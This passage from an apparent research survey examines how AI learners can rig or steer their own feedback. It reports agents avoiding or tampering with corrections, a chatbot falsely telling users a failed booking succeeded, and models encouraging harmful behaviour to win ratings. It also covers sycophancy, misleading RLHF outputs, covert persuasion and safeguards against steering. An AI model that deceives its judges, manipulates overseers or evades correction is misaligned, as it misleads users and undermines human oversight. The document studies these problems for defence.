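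In the third row, the ordinary learner asks its father because he is closer. When the parents agree, it averages 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, which lowers the overall average to 2.45. This process is unriggable, and the learner isn't pushing towards either career. It asks whichever parent is closer, and its goal doesn't specify that only the mother's answer counts.

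These results come from a tiny world in which the researchers decided what counted as correct, so they don't show how often a practical system would steer. But the learner came to avoid questions and ask pointless ones through ordinary trial and error, without anyone programming it to do either.

### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term feedback tampering for cases in which a learner influences how humans train or update its reward function. Choosing a question to get a particular answer is a mild form, and replacing the human's answer is an extreme one.

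In one example, a learner is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. The learner can correct this by visiting the user. It can also walk over two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary learner that maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

One remedy is to have the learner judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from adopting one that gives higher rewards. But if the learner foresees that a correction would change its later actions, its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, much as the first Cake or Death agent avoids asking. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that plans as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. This learner has no reason to seek or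 avoid a correction. In the example, it lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.

Another remedy, direct learning, treats the intended goal as a fixed unknown and the user's answers as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues analyse the learner's incentives with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. If every path from the answers to the reward passes through the learner's later actions, the answers can raise the reward only by helping the learner choose those actions. Then the learner's only reason to influence an answer is to make it more informative.

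This result depends on three assumptions. The answers must affect the world only through what the learner does, they must reveal nothing except the user's goal, and the reward must not depend on them. The second assumption may often fail for a robot that asks people about their homes, since an answer such as "not that way, the floor is wet" reveals both what the user wants and a fact about the home.

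Even when the assumptions hold, a motive to gather information can cause harm, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The method also depends heavily on the answer model, which the designers must specify. The learner never observes the intended goal, so it can't check from its data whether it is interpreting the answers correctly.

### Using the answer that people would have given

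Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of a reward written in an envelope. If the learner is told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. They therefore propose using the reward that somebody would have written an hour from now if they had never switched the learner on. The learner can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what the person would otherwise have written.

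In the general method, the designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, the learner works out which goal would have resulted from following that policy. That goal is the right one for that environment, regardless of what the learner actually does. In the grid experiment, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the second learner's goal was whatever she would say.

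For a learner that asks questions, the default policy could be a fixed, neutral questionnaire. The delivery robot could still ask about a night video, but the answer would count only as evidence of how the overseer would have answered the questionnaire. The robot would then gain nothing by choosing the question whose answer would benefit it most.

The drawback is that humans can no longer freely revise what the system is learning. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can influence the modifications. The designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

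Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This is a serious loss, because many corrections are reactions to something the learner has done. For example, Christiano and colleagues' system learned to play endless rallies in Pong, and only new answers about that behaviour could have corrected it. Under a default policy that never produces such rallies, the user would not see them or object to them.

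They suggest combining this approach with the planner that neither seeks nor avoids corrections. The system would learn from counterfactual answers but have no reason to resist a change to the learning process. If the process caused trouble, people could replace it with the current reward function. This would restore some human control, but people would still have to notice the trouble.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method that needs no imagined answers. After each action, it adjusts the reward functions so that their average doesn't depend on which action the learner chose. The result is unriggable, but it can include goals such as 1.5 times one reward function minus half of another, which would reward the learner for doing badly at something people may want.

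### Can a rational learner expect to change its own mind?

The theory of probability seems to rule out steering. Suppose a learner thinks its overseer may prefer fast driving, and call this hypothesis F. For any yes-or-no question,

P(F) = P(yes) × P(F | yes) + P(no) × P(F | no)

The learner may become more or less confident after hearing the answer, but on average its confidence stays the same, so no question should push its beliefs in a direction it can predict. This objection holds for a learner that treats answers as evidence about a fixed fact and interprets them correctly, and it explains why uninfluenceable processes are always unriggable.

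However, some processes only look like learning about a fixed fact. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, describes a coin on a rock. A learner starts with a probability of one half that the coin will show heads in two hours, and will update after looking at it in one hour. But it may also turn the coin over while looking. The rule "Start at 50-50 and believe what the programmer says" has the same problem if the learner can influence what the programmer says.

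The post also describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A system will adopt a guard's answer as its goal once it is 99% sure that the guard is honest. If it is 98% sure about one guard, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find "death" easier to achieve, it does best to stop investigating so that it never reaches 99%.

Steering is also possible if the learner predicts answers with one model and interprets them with another. A language model may predict people's responses to leading questions well, while the reward model it trains uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't account for wording. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to think fast driving is worth 1 more or 1 less than careful driving. The formula gives a 73% chance that the answer matches this preference, so the reward model then assigns a 73% probability to the overseer preferring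 whichever style they picked, even if the question's wording led them to pick it.

Now the learner adds a push of 1 towards fast driving through its wording. An overseer who likes fast driving picks it 88% of the time, and one who dislikes it picks it 50% of the time, or 69% on average. The reward model's average confidence that the overseer prefers fast driving becomes

0.69 × 0.73 + 0.31 × 0.27 = 0.59

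The reward model's average confidence started at 0.50, so the learner has moved it in a predictable direction. If the model had accounted for the wording, it would have been 64% confident after "fast" and 19% confident after "careful", and the average would have stayed at 0.50.

### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

Whoever chooses the question can still benefit from that choice, even when the answer is interpreted correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including what to ask an expert witness, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

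With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in 3/7 of cases when the defendant is innocent.

| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
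| Probability of guilt after this result | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge's decision | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for each defendant she convicts and 0 for each she acquits, so her beliefs still average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as probability theory requires. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between the verdicts and is assumed to convict, but a slightly more accurate investigation would make her prefer to convict. She is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

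A learner could play the prosecutor's role if people use the answers to its questions to make a decision. Suppose developers will allow fast driving only if they are at least 50% sure that the overseer accepts it, and they are now 30% sure. The learner asks whether fast driving is acceptable on an empty road. An overseer who accepts it in general always says yes, and one who does not says yes three times in seven. A yes therefore raises the developers' confidence to exactly 50%, so they will allow fast driving 60% of the time, even though they understand how the question works. The answer to a question about a busy street might have been much more informative.

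This works because the decision changes abruptly at a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the person choosing the test can usually gain if the decision-maker has a limited number of options, doesn't already choose the favoured one, and would choose it after learning something the tester would willingly share. If the robot's score rose in a straight line with the developers' confidence, no choice of question would help, because the question can't change their average confidence.

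A learner that shares the overseer's goal has no reason to limit information in this way. Better information helps it choose better actions, so the most revealing question is best for both. The persuasion result therefore applies to a learner that benefits from the same decision whatever the truth is, such as a robot whose score includes the deliveries it makes but not the pedestrians it frightens.

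This also limits what the likelihood argument from market research can guarantee. With the right answer model, the estimate of what the overseer wants will fairly reflect the answers, but the learner may have chosen questions whose answers leave that estimate just above the threshold.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with the judge would gain the prosecutor more. The judge in this model reasons without error, so the prosecutor cannot shift her average belief. Real overseers and developers lack this protection if they don't know how a question affects the answers. A learner can then shift their average belief as well as choose how the evidence falls around the threshold.

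### When the overseer is part of the goal

An uninfluenceable process removes the learner's gain from steering it towards an easier goal, but not every reason to manipulate the overseer. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. If the learner's actions can't affect the choice of this reward function, the process is unriggable, but the learner would still gain by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

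The definition also assumes that there is a fixed fact about what the overseer wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when the learner can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it changes him so that he values each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it gains by changing him.

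Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those early preferences may encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A counterfactual learner could do the same if its default policy leaves Charlie as he was.

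Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when a person changes. Each one either gives the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that in many situations it should do nothing. They also point out that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes in a person are legitimate.

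## When humans judge the learner's own outputs

When people train a chatbot by comparing responses, the chatbot has usually written both of them. It therefore writes most of each query, even though the procedure has no step called query synthesis and nobody designed it to let the model generate queries.

### One round of training

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical round of online preference learning. Developers start with a batch of instructions like those users send. The current model writes two responses to each instruction, choosing its words partly at random so that the two differ. A judge picks the better response in each pair. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones and less likely to write ones like those rejected. The updated model writes the pairs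 for the next batch.

Suppose a user believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how much further away an astronaut could still see it. One of the model's responses corrects the mistake, while the other accepts it and gives a distance. If the judge shares the user's belief and picks the second response, the model becomes more likely to accept false premises. In the next round, there will be more pairs in which both responses accept a false premise, so the judge will have fewer chances to choose a correction.

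The model's responses are fluent text, and every one is feasible because the model has just produced it, so the overseer doesn't face blurred digits or impossible car journeys. But unlike a clip of a robot, a response can include claims in its own favour, such as "I have checked this carefully". These claims can lead the overseer just as slanted wording in a question would. Training favours whatever the overseer approves, including responses that only look right.

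The delivery robot that chose between daytime and night videos had to predict how an answer would affect its later score. A chatbot does not need to make such a prediction, because training directly rewards each response that people approve. Three claims should therefore be kept separate. Experiments with people support the first, that a model's outputs mislead the people who judge them. The evidence is mixed on the second, that training rewards misleading outputs. The third is that a model selects what its judges compare in order to shape its own training, and the experiments on comparison training have not tested for this.

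### Convincing answers and correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between what people approve and what is correct, using models that had not been told to deceive anyone. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

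After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared the first group's verdicts with answers that several readers had agreed on without a time limit, and the students' verdicts with the results of a full set of tests for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Judges' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
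|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. Judges also became more confident in their mistakes.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious problems with the training behind these results. The software had cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, a model can raise its reward only by making its answers sound right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately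 to imitate real human judging, but their paper does not mention this.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the cut stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

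The original experiment still shows that people with limited time accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but it provides little evidence of how often competent training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment measured how strong the incentive to mislead is in practice, though they do not dispute that training on human approval creates one.

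### When the judge is the user

Paid raters are harder to target than users. The model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal much more about that user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, and they couldn't see the tool. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

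In a therapy-like scenario, some simulated users gave good ratings to responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change, since those tests rarely involve the users it had learned to treat differently.

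Another language model simulated the users, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of users rate responses this way. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to treat users differently without any step that chooses which questions to ask, because the training relied only on random variation in the model's responses.

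A less extreme version occurred in a deployed system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

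Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting problems caused by that reward.

### Does training reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when it should disagree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model will increase it. In the idealised form of this training,

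new P(response) ∝ old P(response) × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pursues the reward. Suppose 20% of a model's responses accept a user's false belief and 80% correct it, and that the reward model scores acceptance 1 higher. Training with β at 1 raises the share that accept the belief to 40%, and with β at 2 it reaches 65%. A model that never accepted the belief would not start to, because the formula only reweights responses that the model might already give.

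Responses that accept the belief can become more common even when corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose every correction earns 1, while one in ten accepting responses earns 5 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the share of accepting responses falls from 20% to 19%. With β at 1, the few that earn 5 carry enough weight to raise the share to 59%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to bias in the human comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in three public datasets. They used an automatic grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to rate how much each response validated the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more validating than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less validating.

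| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Pairs in which the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally validating. Many of the positive differences came from cases in which the user was right. But a reward model could still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The differences between datasets suggest that it matters who judges and what instructions they receive.

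Information about the user has a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They tested finished models, so the result doesn't show what training rewarded, but it suggests that a model given more information about its judge will agree with that judge more often.

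Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training, using copies their developers had published after each stage. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

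In one of the biggest increases, the model OLMo 3 went from agreeing with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% during its final training stage, which used automatically checkable rewards. The results from the earlier stages don't fully rule out human comparisons as a cause, because developers often train models on example responses written by other models, and those models may have learned to flatter people from comparisons. The three open models were also fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

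Experiments that more directly reward approval or persuasion show clearer effects, though not always. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model whose responses earned the top satisfaction rating more than 80% of the time after training on feedback, up 48% from before. The paper also reports more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the reward depended only on how far a simulated listener's beliefs moved. With stubborn listeners, one model's invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found in a test on people that training a model on persuasive examples increased its effect on their attitudes, but further training on preferences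 did not increase it further.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the judges reward. Wen and colleagues' reward models couldn't check an answer against the story, and simulated listeners rewarded any change of mind. Most pairs in the public datasets give agreement no advantage. A developer therefore can't assume that human comparisons are safe, or that they are the main cause of sycophancy, without examining the comparisons used.

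### Drift over repeated rounds

Even a small preference can grow when the model writes each new set of pairs. Suppose half of a model's responses use bullet points. When only one response in a pair has them, the judge picks it 60% of the time, and each new model imitates the chosen responses. If p is the share of responses with bullet points, the share in the next round is

p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share of responses with bullet points rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 69% after four and 89% after ten. By then only one pair in five includes both a response with bullet points and one without, down from one in two at the start, so a judge who has grown tired of bullet points has fewer chances to express that preference.

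Kim and colleagues found drift of this kind in two existing methods. They sorted the reasons for preferring a response into categories such as style, tone and informativeness, and had GPT-4o identify the most prominent ones in each model's responses. Over four rounds, the mix of categories moved steadily away from the initial mix. Responses also got longer, from an average of 1,409 characters after training on an initial set of preferences to 1,709 with one method and 2,412 with the other after four more rounds.

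The two methods also got worse at matching human judgements of which responses were harmless and honest. Kim and colleagues' own method assigns features to each instruction so that their overall mix stays close to the original, then tells the model which features to aim for. Its agreement with people rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, and its responses averaged 1,187 characters.

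No human judged the new pairs in this experiment. In one of the existing methods a reward model judged them, and in the other the model being trained judged its own responses. The drift therefore shows how a judge's bias can accumulate, but not how fast it would accumulate with human judges, who might notice the responses all becoming alike.

### How far covert influence goes

A chatbot might also influence its judges more gradually, by changing what they believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The 3,160 participants first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version,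 and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. The open conversation moved it 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale detected the covert effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

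Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because people who probably heard the arguments more often were no more persuaded. Covert mentions were also shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212 for the open argument. Even so, people rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

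Neither figure measures steering through questions, because the chatbot made statements, the researchers decided which way it should argue, and nobody trained it on the participants' opinions. Steering a comparison doesn't require a lasting change of belief, since it only has to affect one choice as the overseer makes it. The 21-point effect might overstate what a learner could achieve, because someone comparing two responses doesn't normally have a whole conversation with a system arguing for one of them.

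The 1-point effect might understate the influence on an overseer, who can't avoid the subject of a question they have to answer. An earlier test in the same study came closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This shifted opinions roughly five times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

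Small shifts can also matter more in training than in an election. If a slant raised the chance of choosing one of two equally good responses from 50% to 51%, the Bradley-Terry model would score that response 0.04 higher. With β at 10, this would raise the odds of the trained model writing that kind of response by about half, according to Shapira and colleagues' formula. The persuasion experiment can't show whether such a slant would occur.

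### Selecting comparisons to shape training

In the usual procedure, the model writes two responses and both go to the judge without any selection. Some methods add a selection step. In Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, a small language model writes several responses to each prompt. An acquisition function then picks one that seems good and a rival for it. The rival can be another strong response, the one for which the reward model's prediction of the winner is least certain, or one chosen by balancing these two criteria.

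Reward models trained on 1,400 comparisons of selected pairs predicted the preferred response 59.7% of the time with the best setting, compared with 56.1% for pairs chosen at random. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run. Cercola and colleagues used another reward model in place of a human judge, so they could not measure whether the selected responses were more likely to mislead people.

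This learner writes its queries and helps select them, but that is not evidence of steering, because the researchers wrote the acquisition function and it has no term for how the answers will affect the model's later rewards. A bias towards strong responses could still create a problem, because the reward model's scores determine which responses count as strong. If it overrates confident answers, judges will see more pairs of confident answers and fewer that pair a confident answer with a cautious one.

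In comparison training, the responses a model writes can affect which reward model the process produces, so the process may well be riggable. But ordinary training gives a response no credit for its effect on later rounds, so a motive to steer the process would have to come from elsewhere, such as a goal the model had already acquired. Wen and colleagues' experiment with judges and Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users can't settle whether models have such a motive, because in both a misleading response earned more reward immediately. To find out, researchers would need to hold that immediate reward fixed, change what the model believes its judges' answers will be used for, and see whether it gives them different responses to compare.

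## Safeguards and what each one leaves open

Designers can protect the training data without first determining whether a model has a motive to steer. The simplest protection is to let the overseer decline to answer a question.

### Letting the overseer decline

An overseer who can only choose between two options must guess when a query shows a blur, an impossible event or two clips that look the same. A third option keeps those guesses out of the data, but its meaning has to be clear. In an audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose response A, response B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label covers both answers the annotator knows are wrong and answers nobody could assess. A reward model that receives this label can't distinguish the two cases, even though the first is a clear judgement.

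Ties are evidence that two options are close in worth. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to include them:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B)))

Swapping A and B gives the chance of choosing B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. θ is at least 1 and sets how readily the overseer calls a tie. If θ is 2, two equally good options produce A, B and a tie a third of the time each, while a gap of 3 in worth leaves a 7% chance of a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding tied pairs to the data for a standard training method made results worse in tests on translation and summarisation. Versions of the method that gave ties their own probability could use the same pairs without that loss. However, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) describes preference datasets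 with ties as scarce.

People also decline questions less often than they should. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired workers to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. The workers declined 3% of the film plots and got at least 40% wrong. Their accuracy was higher on news articles (74%, with 3% declined) and consumer complaints (79%, with 8% declined), but they still declined few texts. So a low refusal rate is weak evidence that people can answer a learner's questions.

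Some researchers discourage refusals to choose. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots and were told to avoid calling two clips equal. To help with ambiguous pairs, the screen showed each clip's score under the task's true reward. The paper reports that volunteers often preferred the lower-scoring clip anyway, so they weren't just copying the scores. But the scores still suggested an answer, and volunteers had the least reason to resist it when a pair was ambiguous.

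A refusal can itself teach the learner something. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, looked again at the consumer complaints and found that workers answered 97% of the texts a classifier found easiest and 83% of those it found hardest. In simplified form, they value a question at

r × L + r(1 − r) × s²

where r is the chance of an answer, L is the information in the label, and s is how strongly the chance of an answer depends on what the learner is trying to estimate. The second term is zero if the overseer always answers or never does, because the learner then finds out nothing from whether an answer arrives.

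Allowing for the chance of a refusal matters more in practice than learning from the refusals. In one simulation, a learner that asked about its least certain cases got answers to only about 20% of its questions, while learners that allowed for refusals got answers to about 40%. Learning from the refusals as well produced only one clear gain, a reduction in the error rate of about 0.01 percentage points. With the real workers' refusals, the method that did both had an error rate of 23.1% after 600 extra questions, against 23.2% for a method that only allowed for the chance of a refusal. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan replaced every label a worker gave with the correct one, so their result doesn't cover workers who guess when they should decline.

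Discarding refused questions is a problem when those questions matter, as with the kidney patients. A developer can instead send them to other people. Totakura and colleagues found that asking several workers about the same text tended to work better than looking for the single best worker. On film plots, the method that trained the best classifier bought several opinions on about 4 texts per round and got 3 of them right. The method that trained the worst classifier spread its budget over 28 texts and got 13 right.

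Workers can still agree on a wrong answer. For 89 of the 3,000 news articles, no worker chose the official category. One of these articles reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers chose "Business" and one chose "Sports", but the official category was "World". "Business" was arguably the better answer, which suggests that some of the errors are in the official categories rather than the workers' answers.

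### Mixing in random control questions

A learner can choose a slanted set of questions that are all easy to answer, so overseers' refusals won't reveal the slant. To detect it, developers can mix in control questions drawn at random from a pool that people wrote. The learner has no influence over the content, wording or timing of these questions. Overseers should not know which questions are controls, or they may answer them more carefully.

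Developers can keep some answers to both the learner's own questions and the random control questions out of training, then test whether the reward model predicts them. A learner that asks about what it can't predict should do worse on its own questions than on the controls. If it does much better on its own questions, it may be avoiding cases that would expose its mistakes. Developers can also train a second reward model on random questions alone and check where the two disagree. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, uses a similar design, training one group of classifiers on up to 530 human labels for actively chosen items and another on the same number for random items.

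Each control uses up an answer that the learner might have put to better use. The loss may be small when real people answer, since *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found no benefit from actively choosing questions when the answers were crowd-sourced. Random questions may also get more accurate answers. The table compares two of the methods that Totakura and colleagues tested, both of which assigned questions to workers at random.

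| Texts | Correct labels, random questions | Correct labels, questions the classifier was least sure about |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

These are averages over three runs, so any one of the differences could be noise, but all three point the same way.

Random controls often miss rare dangers. If 1 item in 500 shows a dangerous situation, 100 controls have only an 18% chance of including one. The pool they are drawn from also contains only situations its writers thought of, which would not have included the endless rallies in Pong. Controls can therefore check a learner's questions about common cases, but the overseer still needs the learner's own questions to cover unusual ones.

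### Asking the same question in different words

Controls show that something is wrong, but not whether the wording caused the problem. To find out, auditors can keep the options the same and change only the wording.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors take a comparison from a learner's ordinary questions and recruit 800 people. They assign 400 at random to the learner's wording and 400 to a neutral wording. Option A gets 62% of the choices under the learner's wording and 50% under the neutral one. The standard error of the 12-point gap is

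√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) = 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The gap is 3.4 times its standard error, and if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner that ignored the effect of its wording would overrate option A by 0.49.

The calculation assumes 800 separate people. If 40 people each answered ten times in each group, each person's answers would resemble one another and the true standard error would probably be larger. The result also does not show why the learner's wording had this effect. The learner may have picked up a habit from its training data, or it may have added a relevant fact that the neutral version should have included too.

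Auditors who disagree about which wording is neutral can instead reverse the learner's question, so that "Don't you agree that A is better?" becomes "Don't you agree that B is better?" If 62% of overseers choose A with the first version and 38% with the second, the average is 50% and the effects of the two wordings cancel. A developer can get most of this protection without an audit by sending each version to half the overseers. But the two wordings may not sway overseers equally, and reversal doesn't correct for a fact that both versions leave out.

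Small effects take many answers to detect. An audit needs about 270 answers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, and about 4,400 for a 3-point gap. A language model also rarely writes the same sentence twice, so auditors have to group similar questions. If half the questions in a group push towards A and half towards B, the group will look neutral. Taking the questions from ordinary use, as in the example, at least prevents the learner from wording its questions more carefully for an audit.

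### Giving the wording to a separate system

Developers can try to prevent slanted wording by letting the learner choose the options while something else writes the question. The writer should not know which answer the learner predicts or which would earn the learner more reward. Similarly, the annotators who used the "Both bad / cannot judge" label didn't know which model had written each response or which response an automatic scorer preferred.

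The simplest way to write a question is to insert a feature's name into a fixed template, as Merker and colleagues' robot does for the notes it adds. A robot using this template can name the wrong feature, but it can't praise one of the trajectories. But a template can't explain an unusual case, which is often why developers want a language model to write the question.

A second language model is more flexible but may share the learner's faults. Suppose the model writing the questions slants 10 in 100, and the model reviewing them misses one slanted question in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the writing model's habits, about one slanted question reaches the overseer. If both models learned the same habits from similar data, the reviewer may miss all ten. Even people who work separately can share mistakes, as the workers did on those 89 news articles. Templates and human writers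 are less likely to share the learner's habits, so developers should include some questions from both in any test of a second model.

Having a separate writer word the questions also leaves the learner to choose what the questions are about. The delivery robot could still ask about a night video instead of a daytime one, and even perfectly neutral wording would not change the result.

### Removing the reason to steer

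The delivery robot chose the night video because a single score covered both its questions and its deliveries. Designers can separate the two by scoring the questioner only on how much information the answers provide, for instance with the information gain measure that Bıyık and colleagues use. The questioner then gains nothing if fast driving becomes the goal. But the incentive to steer the overseer toward that goal can return if developers later train the questioner on how well the finished robot performs.

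An information score also discourages leading wording only if the answer model accounts for wording. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to value fast driving at 1 more or 1 less than careful driving. A neutral question then provides 0.16 bits of information. Wording that adds a push of 1 towards fast driving reduces this to 0.13 bits, because an overseer who dislikes fast driving now picks it half the time. A questioner whose answer model includes the push will avoid that wording, but one whose model leaves out wording will give both versions the same score. An information score also doesn't measure how much depends on the answer, as in the kidney example.

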